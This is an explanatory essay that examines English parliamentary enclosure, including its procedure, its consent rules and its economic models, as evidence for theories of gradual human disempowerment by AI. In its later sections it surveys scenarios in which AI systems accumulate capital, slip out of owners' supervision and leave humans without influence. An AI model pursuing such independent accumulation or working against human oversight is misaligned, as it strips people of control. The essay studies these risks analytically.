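# English Enclosure as Evidence for AI-Driven Disempowerment

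## What enclosure was, and how Parliament carried it out

Enclosure turned land that villagers farmed or grazed under shared rights into separate private holdings, whose owners could exclude everyone else. English landowners enclosed land over several centuries and by several methods. Between about 1750 and 1830, many did so by obtaining an Act of Parliament for their own parish (the local unit of administration, typically a village and its land), a method historians call parliamentary enclosure.

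Writers on AI have taken up enclosure because ordinary people seem to have lost property, independence and political influence in the process while the economy grew. They use it to think about gradual disempowerment, the thesis that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. The comparison relies on three terms. A worker's fallback, which economists call the outside option, is what he or she can live on after refusing or losing a job. A cow on the common, for instance, was part of a cottager's fallback. Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms because your refusal would hurt the other side and you could bear the consequences. Political voice is the ability to affect collective decisions, whether by voting, petition, local office, organisation or the threat of unrest.

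### The village before enclosure

Barton-upon-Humber, in north Lincolnshire, kept the open-field system almost intact until the 1790s. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) prints maps of the parish before and after enclosure. The earlier map shows three open fields around the settlement, which covered 1,490, 1,190 and 1,890 acres according to Lincolnshire Extensive Urban Survey's *Barton-upon-Humber* (2022). Open fields were large and unfenced, and each farmer held strips scattered across them. A strip's owner could sell it but could not decide alone what to grow on it. Meadows called the Ings ran down to the river in the north. The parish also had pastures for cows and horses, a marsh that people called waste, and the Common Wold, an area of high ground at the southern end used mainly for grazing.

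Local people held common rights over most of this land, meaning they had a recognised right to use it without owning it outright. After the harvest they could graze their animals on the stubble of the open fields. Elsewhere they could cut bracken and furze, dig turf for fuel, and take stone, clay and sand for building.

Barton was a tidier case than most, and as a market town it was also bigger. Heldring and colleagues consider Elmstone Hardwicke in Gloucestershire more typical. Owners there had long been fencing off pieces of land, and one farm had 72 per cent of its land in enclosed plots, with the rest still in the open fields or in claims on the commons.

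Farmers whose strips were mixed together had to coordinate their work. *The Village Labourer* (Hammond and Hammond, 1911) quotes an observer of Middlesex in 1798 who knew of thirty landlords in a single 200-acre field. The manor court, which most of the village's men attended, decided which crops went where and when each field opened for grazing. Its jury was not always independent, since in some manors the lord's steward controlled the choice of jurors. Until 1773, any change of system needed everyone's agreement. Parliament then allowed three-quarters of the occupiers, counted by both number and value, to choose the course of cropping if the owner and the tithe-holder agreed.

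The lord of the manor ranked highest in the village, and the law treated him as owner of the soil of the waste, subject to other people's rights over it. Tenant farmers rented their land. Smallholders owned a few strips or held them by one of the older customary tenures. Cottagers lived mainly by wages, but a cottage often carried the right to pasture an animal or cut fuel, and many cottagers also had a strip or two. Squatters had put up huts on the edge of the common and cleared patches of ground, and their neighbours generally accepted them in time. Young farm servants lived in their employers' houses until they could afford to marry and take a cottage.

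At Stanwell in Middlesex, the enclosure award listed four large proprietors, twenty-four moderate ones, twenty-four small ones and sixty-six cottagers with common rights. It did not list labourers who had no recognised claim, and historians disagree about how many such labourers an ordinary village had. Hammond and Hammond doubted that many people had neither land nor common rights. Turner (1986), in *Parliamentary Enclosures*, writes that the landless were always the majority. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a right. Many landless villagers used the common by custom, but judges had ruled in Gateward's case of 1603 that the "inhabitants" of a place were too vague a body to hold a right in law. That ruling mattered a good deal when lawyers sorted out the claims.

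### Agreement, piecemeal enclosure and Acts of Parliament

Enclosing a whole parish by agreement required the consent of every landowner, so it worked best where there were few. Sometimes one buyer bought out everyone else, so nobody else held common rights over the land. In piecemeal enclosure, individual farmers withdrew their own strips from the open field and fenced them. The University of Oxford's *Enclosing the English Commons* dates the main wave of these informal enclosures to roughly 1450 to 1640, and notes that lawyers never settled whether piecemeal enclosure was legal. Parliamentary enclosure removed the need for unanimity. Parliament passed the first Act, for Radipole in Dorset, in 1604, but Acts remained rare until the mid-eighteenth century.

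The amount of land enclosed by each route is uncertain because informal agreements left few records. Turner reports J. R. Wordie's estimates that landowners had enclosed about 45 per cent of England by 1500, and that they added 2 per cent in the sixteenth century, 24 per cent in the seventeenth, 13 per cent in the eighteenth and 11.4 per cent between 1800 and 1914. The seventeenth-century figure is uncertain because Wordie's other figures accounted for only three-quarters of the country, and he assigned the missing quarter to the century with the fewest records.

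Parliament worked faster than long-run averages suggest. Turner estimated that Acts enclosed 18 per cent of England in two bursts of about twenty years each, one in the 1760s and 1770s and the other during the wars with France that began in 1793. The Acts enclosed more than half of Oxfordshire, Northamptonshire and Cambridgeshire, but almost nothing in the south-east, the south-west or along the Welsh border. Turner thought that private agreements became minor compared with the Acts after 1750. But Heldring and colleagues cite later work in local archives that found agreements just as common as Acts in four southern counties, so his judgement probably holds better for the Midlands than for the country as a whole.

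Counts of the Acts differ mostly because they cover different things. UK Parliament's *Key dates* gives 5,265 Acts between 1604 and 1914, of which 3,828 fall between 1750 and 1819. Heldring and colleagues use a standard register that lists 5,383, about 2 per cent more. *ArcGIS shapefile of Parliamentary Enclosures in England, 1606-1902* (Satchell and Boothman, 2017) counts places instead and gives 4,883 parishes. One Act could deal with a field that several parishes shared, and some parishes had more than one Act. Totals nearer 4,000 cover a shorter period. Gilbert Slater's count, which Hammond and Hammond reproduce, stops at 1844 and has 2,706 Acts for open fields (some with waste attached) and 1,385 for waste alone.

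UK Parliament's *Enclosing the land* gives a total of 6.8 million acres enclosed up to 1914, just over a fifth of England. The Acts Slater counted covered about 6.04 million acres, and Hansard (1911) records a minister telling the Commons that the Acts of 1845 to 1899 had enclosed a further 534,618 acres in England. Together these come to about 6.6 million acres, close to Parliament's total. University of Oxford's figure of 7 million hectares must be a mistake for acres, since 7 million hectares would be more than half the country.

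### From petition to award

Parliament handled enclosures through private Bills, the form it used for local and personal business such as divorces. Hammond and Hammond describe in great detail how this worked in practice. They sided with the labourers, but many of their sources on procedure were supporters of enclosure or Parliament's own committees.

The process began with talks among the landowners and a petition for leave to bring in a Bill. One signature could be enough. Lord Carbery petitioned to enclose 1,200 acres at Laxton in 1772, and the Commons dealt with the Bill in nineteen days. Heldring and colleagues describe an open public meeting at this stage, and some parishes held one, but Arthur Young, an agricultural writer who campaigned for enclosure, reported in 1771 that the large proprietors generally settled the main points and chose their attorney before calling any meeting.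 Until 1774 petitioners did not have to tell their neighbours. That year the Commons began to require a notice on the church door for three Sundays in August or September, after one MP's friends had got leave for a Bill before the House had heard a rival landowner's petition against it. Villagers could then at least learn of a scheme in time to oppose it. A large proprietor who objected might stop it or bargain over its terms. A cottager could tear down the notice or help to break up the meeting, but magistrates could treat either as disorder.

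The petition was accompanied by a document listing each landowner, the value of the holding, and whether the owner consented, dissented or stayed neutral. Parliament set no official threshold for consent until 1836, when a general Act specified two-thirds. Before that, as Heldring and colleagues explain, the convention was to require consent from the owners of three-quarters, or sometimes four-fifths, of the land by value.

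Measuring consent by property value settled most contests in advance. Hammond and Hammond imagine a parish in which a squire owns 800 acres of fenced estate, while a hundred cottagers and small farmers share 200 acres of open field and graze a common of 1,000 acres. The common is not counted, so the squire holds 800 acres out of 1,000, and his consent alone meets even the stricter test. Real cases came close to this. At Wraisbury in Buckinghamshire in 1799, the opponents claimed to be a large majority of the proprietors, but the committee put their property at less than £7 out of nearly £296.

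Committees did not strictly require even three-quarters consent. At Histon and Impington in 1801, the owners of 1,020 of the 3,680 acres had not consented, so consent stood at 72 per cent. The House sent the Bill back, and the committee recalculated consent using land-tax assessments. The new figure was lower, at 62 per cent, but the House seems to have accepted it. Only owners counted, however consent was measured. Cottagers who rented cottages with common rights attached were left out, as were villagers who used the common by custom but could not prove a title. In 1799 a Commons committee proposed that any petition should need the signatures of a quarter of the proprietors, by number as well as value, but the House rejected the proposal.

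Once the House had given leave to introduce it, the Bill went through two readings and then to a committee of MPs, who checked it against the standing orders (the House's written requirements for such Bills) and considered objections. The committee usually included the MPs for the county concerned and its neighbours, along with any others the Bill's manager named. A Commons inquiry reported in 1825 that these committees had generally been made up of the MPs with the most interest in the result.

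A landowner with friends in the House could win concessions at this stage. Lord Strafford objected to the Wakefield Bill and won the right to appoint one of the commissioners. Humbler people had the same right to petition but much less chance of a hearing. In 1791 freeholders and holders of small grazing rights on Holy Island petitioned against a Bill, and the Commons ordered that they be heard at the second reading. Their counsel attended, but members voted 47 to 12 not to call him in. Most villagers could not have paid for counsel. They also could not vote against an MP, since less than a tenth of the population had the vote and cottagers had none.

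Opposition sometimes succeeded. Heldring and colleagues find that about a fifth of enclosure Bills failed, and that breach of standing orders was a leading cause. The Bill for King's Sedgmoor in Somerset was defeated in 1775, by 59 votes to 35, because its text differed from the version the promoters had circulated for consent. Its opponents claimed 749 signatures against 213 in favour, but unlike the Holy Island petitioners, they also had lords of manors on their side. A Bill that passed the Commons went to the Lords, where objectors could petition again, and then received the Royal Assent.

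The Act named a surveyor and the commissioners, usually three, who would divide the land. In the 1790s Sir John Sinclair, president of the Board of Agriculture (a subsidised society for better farming, not yet a ministry), had 1,800 Acts examined to find the normal way of choosing commissioners. The lord of the manor appointed one, and the owner of the tithes, the tenth of farm produce due to the church or to whoever had acquired its claim, appointed another. A majority of the proprietors, again measured by the value of their property, appointed the third. Cottagers had no commissioner of their own, and until 1801 no rule prevented the lord's bailiff from serving as one.

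The surveyor then mapped the parish while the commissioners held meetings to take claims. This was a cottager's first chance to put a case in person. But Acts set a closing date, and some required a written claim that described the property precisely. At Knaresborough the commissioners threw out claims over mistakes in the description. When commissioners eventually divided Sedgmoor, they allowed 1,798 of 4,063 claims. Some of the others may well have been bad, but the totals do not show how many.

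Heldring and colleagues mention appeals to the county magistrates or to the Court of Chancery, but the Acts varied in what appeals they allowed. In five of the twelve enclosures that Hammond and Hammond compared, the commissioners' ruling on claims was final, or nearly so. In another five, a dissatisfied claimant could bring a lawsuit if he could afford one. Historians now mostly accept that there was little corruption in the process, and W. E. Tate, who spent years on the records, thought the commissioners were almost excessively careful about legality. Even careful commissioners, however, decided claims according to the rights that people could prove.

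The commissioners' last act was the award, a legal document with a map, which they posted at the church and had read in public. It extinguished the common rights and gave each owner compact blocks of land in place of scattered strips. At Kingston Deverill in Wiltshire, the commissioners worked from June 1782 to August 1785. *The Enclosures of Barton-upon-Humber 1793* (Russell 1960) dates the process at Barton from 1793 to 1796, while Heldring and colleagues have it starting in 1797. The later map of Barton shows new roads, no common land, and blocks of land given to the tithe-owners in exchange for their tithe. Three families who had pushed for the enclosure, including the tithe-owners, held 63 per cent of the parish afterwards, counting any land they had owned before.

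The landowners paid for the lawyers, the survey, the commissioners, the roads and the fences in proportion to their holdings, though many Acts spared the tithe-owner the cost of fencing. Turner puts the true cost, including fencing, at up to £12 an acre, compared with an older estimate of £2 to £3. Heldring and colleagues, relying on an earlier book of his, treat £12 as a low average. At £12 an acre, the owner of 20 acres owed £240 at the time of enclosure, almost five times the yearly income of such a farm. Opposing the Bill added to the expense, which gave small owners another reason to sign. In 1796 the Board of Agriculture drafted a general Bill under which the other owners would have paid for the fences of those who could not. A parliamentary committee removed that provision and instead offered small owners permission to mortgage their new plots.

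## Three readings of enclosure as evidence about AI

Some people who write about AI treat enclosure as a warning that an economy can grow while many of the people in it become poorer and weaker. Others find it reassuring because of how rich England later became. A third group thinks enclosure is the wrong comparison, because AI may affect workers in a way that enclosure did not. Few of these writers say much about enclosure itself. The fullest theory behind the warning does not discuss it, and the most direct argument about it took place in the comments under a forum post.

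### Enclosure as a warning

The theory comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). They ask why markets, governments and cultures serve ordinary people as well as they do, though far from perfectly. One reason is that people deliberately steer these institutions by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The larger reason, in their view, is that the institutions cannot function without people. A firm needs staff and customers. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has a practical reason to keep them educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

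Drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that governments extended political rights and paid for schools partly because they needed skilled workers and an army willing to fight. Even a dictator depends on guards who can refuse an order. This dependence is weaker in countries that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states. Their governments have less need to tax citizens, so they find it easier to ignore them. If AI companies came to pay most of the taxes, and machines did most of the policing and fighting, other governments could end up in the same position. Citizens might keep the vote, but officials would have less to lose by disregarding it.

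The economic argument is similar. In the United States the labour share, the part of total income that goes to workers rather than to owners of land or capital, has stayed near 60 per cent for more than a century. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Firms make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get that money from wages. If AI systems took over the work, people would lose their wages and with them much of their influence over what the economy produces. A government could tax the owners and share out the proceeds, but Kulveit and colleagues think this would not solve the problem, because citizens would come to depend on the state for their income as the state stopped depending on them.

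This can happen without anyone planning it, because a firm that insists on human staff loses business to one that does not, and a government that insists on human officials and soldiers risks falling behind its rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose influence but stay comfortable. The economy grows, and people live on shares or state payments while AI systems make a growing share of decisions. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and culture are in some ways livelier than ever but who have little influence in the countries they live in. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs in a rich economy. This could happen if AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, which might make food and housing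 unaffordable even while entertainment was almost free.

The paper comes closest to enclosure in its point about land. It argues that a resource goes to whoever can get the most out of it, and that people who lived on it less productively have to find another living. But Kulveit and colleagues also stress that every past society, however badly it treated people, still relied on them, which left them some influence and put some limit on the harm. A farmer who took over part of a common still needed men to reap and thresh. So enclosure cannot be an example of the extreme outcome. At most it can show that people who lose one source of independence become weaker even while others still need their work.

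The person who did make the argument from enclosure was a reader of *The problem* (2025), an introduction to the risk of human extinction from AI. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superhuman AI to be lethal if anyone builds it with current methods, posted it on the forum LessWrong on 5 August 2025. In the comments, this reader argued that economic agents much cleverer than today's firms could take everything ordinary people own without breaking any rules. Manipulative advertising, contracts with small print and lobbying for new laws are all legal already. (The reader first wrote that "all" humans would lose out, and later corrected this to "most".)

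When someone pointed out that capitalism and property rights had lasted a long time, the reader answered that plenty of past societies had expected to be fine, and gave enclosure as an example. An English elite had deliberately enriched itself by impoverishing most of the country. Although the economy did well, people who had lived off the land became landless workers, and most of them stayed poor until they died. An elite with AI could again take away things that people like about their lives, if it found this profitable.

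Some of this history is wrong. The Acts covered only about a fifth of England, and if Turner is right about the landless majority, the Acts cannot have dispossessed most of the country. The reader's claim that the government killed those who resisted is true of Kett's Rebellion in 1549, but opponents of the later Acts mostly petitioned, or pulled down notices and fences. Landowners also promoted enclosure parish by parish, each for their own reasons, rather than acting as one body. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' picture of many separate decisions better than the reader's picture of a deliberate one. The comment is more accurate about legality, since Parliament broke no law when it extinguished common rights.

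A more careful warning from the same decades concerns cotton. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), go back to David Ricardo, who at first thought that machinery would benefit every class and in 1821 withdrew the claim as far as workers were concerned. They suggest that the textile industry changed his mind. Cotton became one of the largest industries in Britain, but the real wages of cotton weavers did not rise for decades. From E. P. Thompson, the historian of the English working class, they take the point that weavers also lost control of their working day when production moved from cottages into closely supervised factories. (Thompson regarded enclosure as robbery of one class by another, but their case does not rest on that.)

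They conclude that automation can raise wages if it also creates new tasks for people or leads other industries to hire more of them, but that wages are unlikely to rise where workers lack the power to claim a share of the gains. In their view, AI might raise average productivity while replacing many workers and making the remaining jobs worse.

Timcke, in *The Enclosure of the Mind*, does apply the idea of enclosure to AI, and to a group that nobody would call peasants. Lawyers, accountants, engineers and software developers sell their labour like anyone else. They have had unusual leverage over employers because their expertise could not easily leave their heads. An employer who wanted the knowledge had to keep the person. Factories had already reduced employers' reliance on craftsmen's knowledge, and Timcke thinks AI now does the same with professional judgement. On this view, what matters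 most about a machine is how it changes relations between employer and worker, and the gain in output comes second. The comparison with common land is loose, since a lawyer whose firm has copied her knowledge into a machine still has the knowledge. What she loses is the employer's need to come to her for it. (A separate comparison, which Nwachukwu (2026), in *We are in a digital version of the enclosures*, makes by likening technology companies to the old landowners, concerns who controls shared digital resources such as the material used to train AI.)

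### The five links of the warning

None of these writers sets out the whole argument from start to finish. Together, though, they suggest a chain of five links.

1. **A resource gains value.** In England this was land, which could bring in more once a single owner controlled it. With AI it might be computing power, electricity, data or the know-how of skilled workers.
2. **Property rules change.** Parliament replaced shared rights with private ones. For AI, the change might come through court rulings, licences or the terms of an employment contract.
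3. **The fallback goes.** A cottager without grazing has to sell the cow, and then has less to live on if he turns down a farmer's offer.
4. **Consent matters less.** People who cannot afford to refuse have to accept worse terms, and those in power have less reason to ask what they want.
5. **Incomes suffer later.** Employers and governments use their stronger position, and living standards fall or stop keeping up with growth.

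If the steps happen in this order, someone who watches only wages will see nothing wrong until people have already lost the means to do much about it. The chain can also stop early, with consent mattering less but incomes holding up. That is relative disempowerment, and it becomes absolute if incomes collapse.

The writers support different parts of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues mostly explain why consent would matter less, and their explanation doesn't require any change in the law. Acemoglu and Johnson explain why workers with little bargaining power might end up with poor wages in a growing industry. Timcke describes how a group could lose its leverage while its members still had their jobs. The LessWrong comment argues that a change in property rules leads to poverty but says little about how, which gave its critics something to object to.

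### Enclosure as a reassurance

The first person to reply in the LessWrong thread asked whether the commenter really thought England had not done fine. The respondent argued that in the century after Parliament's main push for enclosure, England led the industrial revolution and became the first country where living standards rose substantially and kept rising, for every class. Enclosure had probably helped by making farms more productive, which gave England more food than ever before. The respondent conceded that inequality grew and that many people were worse off, especially during Engels' pause, the decades of early industrialisation when output per worker rose much faster than real wages. Even so, the respondent thought the example as a whole proved the opposite of what the commenter wanted.

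This reply challenges the claim that incomes suffer. On this view, some people lost land and some of them became poorer, but the losses were temporary and smaller than the gains. The reply is compatible with commoners having lost bargaining power. If living standards rose anyway, that loss was less dangerous than the warning implies.

The reply combines two claims. The first, that living standards eventually rose, is beyond serious dispute. The second, that enclosure deserves much of the credit, is harder to establish, and the order of events is not enough to do so. England might have industrialised with more of its commons intact, or with better compensation for the people who used them. The first claim is enough to argue that a country can recover from a change like this, but arguing that the change was worth it also requires the second.

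The commenter answered that the claim was only that "we" would not be fine, meaning the people alive at the time, and not that people would never be fine again. Engels' pause lasted decades, so a labourer who lost his grazing in his thirties might well have died before it ended. His grandchildren's higher wages did not compensate him. He had also lost a way of life, parts of which he liked, and a rise in wages does not measure that loss.

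The two sides then argued about how to add up gains and losses. A defender of enclosure pointed out that any policy looks bad if one counts only the people it harmed, and that reforms of this kind usually create many more winners than losers. The commenter replied that AI might also create more winners than losers, but the winners could be a trillion AIs and a handful of humans, and the losers most humans. This is a good answer because the reassuring version of the history depends on the winners including the losers' descendants. In England they did, because the new industries needed workers, but nothing guarantees that AI's gains will reach people in the same way.

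Another participant complained that the argument had begun with AI systems taking over from humans and ended with rich humans using AI against poor ones, which is a much more familiar danger. The complaint is fair. Enclosure is a case of some people gaining power over others, and Kulveit and colleagues say that debate has often concentrated on that risk. They add a further risk, that people might hand effective power to the AI systems themselves. Enclosure therefore provides some evidence about the first risk but very little about the second.

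Matthew Barnett gave a more general reason to be less alarmed in a comment on 30 January 2025, the day Kulveit (2025) shared *Gradual Disempowerment* on the Effective Altruism Forum. His example is the aristocracy, which lost much of its influence in the industrial revolution; he does not discuss enclosure. Few people now regret this loss. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, because in a growing economy one group's gain does not have to be another's loss. Most people were not aristocrats, and they benefited from the change. Humans could likewise lose power relative to AI systems and still benefit by trading with them.

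Barnett also makes a moral argument. AI systems may have interests that deserve consideration, and if they do, he thinks it is arbitrary to judge the future only by how much power humans keep. Parents let their children grow up and pursue their own goals, provided they do it peacefully and lawfully, and he thinks people could take the same attitude to AI. Someone who rejects this argument can still accept his economic point.

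Barnett accepts that humans may lose influence but argues that their incomes need not fall as a result. Ian Turner, another commenter, asked what people would have to trade if machines could do almost everything better. Barnett answered that they would have property, and that humans in general could live on it as retired people live on savings, investments and pensions, provided the law protected what they owned. He added that everyone already depends on such protection, because the rest of society could easily overpower any one person and take everything they own if the law did not prevent it.

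Turner was not persuaded. Chimpanzees and dolphins, he wrote, could not have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat. He also suspected that AI systems would invest better than people and would eventually own nearly everything. As an illustration, suppose people start with 99 per cent of all capital and earn 5 per cent a year, AI systems start with 1 per cent and earn 10 per cent, and everyone reinvests everything. The AI systems would own half of all capital after about 99 years. By then people's capital would have grown to about 125 times its starting value. People would be greatly disempowered in relative terms, but they would not be poor unless the prices of the things they need most had risen even more. Land is the obvious candidate for such a rise, because nobody can make much more of it.

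Enclosure raises a different problem for Barnett, whose scenario depends on the law continuing to protect the weaker party's property. The aristocrats in his example had documented titles to their estates, and they sat in Parliament or had relatives there. Cottagers had neither advantage, and the law itself ended their rights to the common. Some owners of common rights received land in exchange, but Parliament recognised only some kinds of claim, and the people whose claims it did not recognise had no say in the decision. Whether Barnett's comparison holds for AI depends partly on whether people would resemble the aristocrats or the cottagers, and anyone who lives mainly by wages and owns little starts out closer to the cottagers.

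### Enclosure as the wrong comparison

The most common reason for rejecting comparisons with the past is that AI may replace human labour, while earlier changes moved it from one job to another. Kulveit and colleagues make this argument about technology in general. Past inventions either made workers more efficient or took over narrow tasks such as weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic. Someone using a calculator still has to know which sum to do. An AI system can increasingly both choose the sum and do it, so a worker who loses one task may find no more sophisticated task to move up to. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* starts from the same possibility, which it calls labour-replacing AI, where human work of almost any kind loses its market value because AIs can do it better, faster or more cheaply.

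A comment under *The problem* considers what this means for property. The commenter argues that capitalism has been good for humans because employers had no cheaper and better substitute for them. It has been much worse for animals, because people have little use for most animals' labour but plenty of use for the land they live on, and the animals cannot stop anyone from taking it. AI systems might stand in the same relation to humans as humans do to animals. On this view, property rights are useful for a while but do not last once one side neither needs nor fears the other.

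None of these writers applies the argument to enclosure, but it is easy to do so. The cottager who lost his cow became more dependent on wages, but he still had his labour, and the farmers around him still wanted to hire it. If AI replaced labour across the board, workers would lose the one asset that enclosure left the cottager. The chain would then break at the fallback, because the English case shows what happens when people lose the alternative to a job, not what happens when they lose the job as well.

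The objection that AI, unlike enclosure, replaces labour weakens the reassuring reading more than the warning, because it implies that AI could be worse. England recovered in an economy that still needed workers, so its recovery is poor evidence that people would recover again. The warning still applies in a modified form, since if people lost bargaining power even when employers needed them, they would presumably lose more if employers did not.

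How far the objection applies depends on how completely AI replaces workers. While some valuable tasks still need people, workers are in something like the cottager's position, with fewer alternatives but something left to sell. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise early in automation and collapse only later, though before machines can do everything. Forecasts of wages under automation differ considerably, but if this model is right, enclosure would be a reasonable comparison for the early stages and a poor one for the end.

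Millidge (2025), in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, thinks the landed aristocracy offers a better parallel. He argues against the idea that humans could let AI do all the work and live on the profits because they own the capital. Aristocrats were in this position when the industrial revolution began. They owned most of the land, which was the main form of capital, and they controlled politics. Industry needed huge investments, which should have favored people who were already rich. Yet within one or two centuries, they had little or no influence.

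He gives several reasons for this. Factories, railways and canals were new kinds of capital with much better returns than land, and people who started with little overtook the old families by investing in them. A landowner could have tried to buy a share of everything, but most of the growth came from new firms that were hard to identify in advance and often grew by reinvesting their own profits. Landowners also knew much less about industry than about farming. They could judge what a field would yield and charge a rent that took nearly all of the surplus, but they could not judge what a mill would earn, so the mill-owner paid the going rate for the site and kept the rest. Millidge expects AI agents to build up savings of their own in much the same way. Finally, business owners often have little control over the people who run their firms, and they would find it harder still to supervise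 managers cleverer and faster than themselves.

Millidge also makes an arithmetical argument. If newcomers keep even 1 per cent of the new wealth in each round of growth, the original owners' share shrinks geometrically. In the simplest version, their share after *n* rounds is 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents today probably capture less than 50 per cent of new wealth. At 50 per cent, their share would fall to about 3 per cent after five rounds. The formula assumes that each round's new wealth is far greater than all the wealth that existed before, so it overstates how quickly the original owners' share would shrink if growth were slower.

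Readers of the essay raised two objections. The first is that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average, so the aristocrats seem to have looked after their families well. Others answered that this counts only the survivors. Revolutions, land reforms and wars ruined many noble families, and the few hundred British peers were only part of the class that lived on rents. Nobody in the discussion had figures on what happened to the rest. The second objection is that the parallel assumes AI systems will work for themselves. If people could make AI reliably loyal to its owners, those owners would be in a very different position from the aristocrats. They would be like a landlord who held a tenth of the country's capital and also had a tenth of its industrialists devoted to making him richer.

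Most of Millidge's conclusions are compatible with Barnett's. Both think people might live far better than they do now while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. They differ over how much the loss of control matters. Barnett is willing to accept it, while Millidge wants to prevent it by stopping anyone from creating AI populations that can support and copy themselves.

Millidge's case challenges the enclosure chain's premise that property rules have to change. The aristocracy's titles to land remained good, at least in the countries that avoided revolution, but the owners lost power anyway because other things became more valuable than land. This is a useful correction, but the two histories overlap, because many of the landlords who gained from enclosure belonged to the class that later declined. They used their control of Parliament to improve their position in farming just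 as the economy was starting to move away from it. The aristocracy is also a better comparison for people with a lot of capital than for people whose main asset is their ability to work.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual disempowerment scenarios treat technology as the force that drives events and society as passive. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops, but in his reading all of them make matters worse. He argues that people form opinions about a technology, organise against it and sometimes change how others use it. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, in which labourers destroyed threshing machines. In 2023, screenwriters in the United States went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Professionals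 who lose work to AI may be better placed to organise than handloom weavers were.

Jedlička expects conflict between people who depend on AI companies for their living and people who have lost work or independence because of them. He also expects outcomes to differ between countries, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls more tightly how companies use AI. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be permanent or the same everywhere, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

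Jedlička disputes the chain's claim that consent simply matters less and less. People who notice that they are losing influence may fight for it while they still have some. This is a real gap in the theory, although he overstates it a little. Kulveit and colleagues do consider rules that would limit AI's influence and taxes that would pay for human participation. They call such limits stopgaps, because the more valuable AI becomes, the more firms and governments gain by getting round them. They also argue that surveillance and automated policing could make protest ineffective. But they do not explain who would resist, when, or with what chance of success. Jedlička's own examples do not settle the matter in his favour. A revolt is evidence that people objected, but not that they had much power left, and he accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

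Enclosure can fill part of this gap, because its records name the people involved and show the rules they worked under. Some Bills failed, so opponents could sometimes block an enclosure, but their power to do so depended on property. The lords of manors at King's Sedgmoor were able to block a Bill, but the freeholders of Holy Island were not.

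## How losing access to land weakens workers: the economic models

A labourer who loses the use of a common may earn the same wage as before but be in a weaker position, because he has less to live on if he refuses the job. The simplest model of this has one farmer and one worker.

### A bargain between a farmer and a worker

Suppose the worker produces goods worth *y*. If he left, he could live on *d*, perhaps the milk from a cow, some fuel and a few days' work elsewhere, and the farmer would make nothing from the job. Any wage between *d* and *y* is better for both of them than parting, and economists often assume that people in this position agree on the midpoint, (*d* + *y*) / 2.

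Suppose that before enclosure *d* is 8 and *y* is 12, so the wage is 10. Enclosure takes away the worker's grazing, which cuts *d* to 4, but it also makes the farm more productive, which raises *y* to 16. The wage is still 10, but the worker's share of what he produces falls from 83 to 62.5 per cent, and the amount he would lose if dismissed, the gap between his wage and his fallback, rises from 2 to 6.

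The wage stays the same whenever output rises by exactly as much as the fallback falls. If output had risen to 18, the wage would have risen to 11, even though the worker's fallback had halved.

The farmer now has more to lose too, since his profit has gone from 2 to 6, so it would be too simple to say that he can walk away more easily. But a worker who drops from 10 to 4 may go hungry, while a farmer with other men in the field can probably wait. The halfway rule leaves this out, because it divides the gain from working together the same way however desperate one of them is.

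Even under the halfway rule, the worker's weaker position lowers his wage as soon as something else changes. If crop prices fall and *y* goes back to 12, his wage drops to 8, although the same output used to bring him 10. Or output may stay at 16 but the farmer may find a replacement, which is easier once the neighbours have lost their grazing too. Suppose he could make a profit of 4 by hiring someone else. He will not accept less than that from the present worker, so the two have only 8 left to divide (16, minus the farmer's 4 and the worker's fallback of 4). The worker gets half of this on top of his fallback, so his wage is again 8. Bargaining power can therefore fall before wages do, because rising output keeps the worker's wage up for as long as it lasts, even though his fallback has already shrunk.

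### Weitzman's argument

In 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman published the best-known formal argument that private ownership can hurt workers, which involves no bargaining. *The distributive impact of privatization*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives a shorter version of the proof.

In a simple model of a common, anyone may use the land and the users share the produce equally. Five users produce 75 between them, nine produce 99 and ten produce 100. Each extra person adds less than the one before because the land is filling up. If people can earn 10 elsewhere, newcomers will keep arriving until there are ten users, each getting 10. The tenth adds only 1 to the total but receives 10, so the other nine each get 1 less than before.

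A private owner who has to pay the going wage of 10 would hire only five people, because the fifth adds 11 to output and a sixth would add only 9. The owner pays out 50, keeps 25 as rent, and sends the other five away to earn 10 each elsewhere. Total output is now 125 instead of 100. Nobody is poorer, and the owner's 25 is a real gain to the economy.

Workers lose when every common is enclosed, because the people who leave all need work and push down the going wage. If the wage falls from 10 to 8, the owner hires a sixth worker, pays 48 in wages and keeps 36 of the 84 that the six produce. Each worker has lost 2, including those who never used this common.

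People on an open common generally receive the average product, which is total output divided by the number of users. An owner pays workers the marginal product, the output added by the last worker, which is always lower than the average when land is filling up. Weitzman concluded that workers must lose unless somebody compensates them, even though private ownership is more efficient. FAO adds that this conclusion also covers a case that sounds much kinder, in which the state sells the land to its former users and keeps the money. They become owners, but they have already paid for the land's future rent through the purchase price.

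Cohen and Weitzman (1975) used this reasoning to explain enclosure in England. In their account, a medieval lord valued land largely for the number of men it supported, since men brought him loyalty, military strength and status. Once lords began to care mainly about income, they could raise it only by having fewer people on the land. They argue that landowners switched from wheat to sheep because sheep needed fewer workers, though villagers might have blamed the sheep for displacing them.

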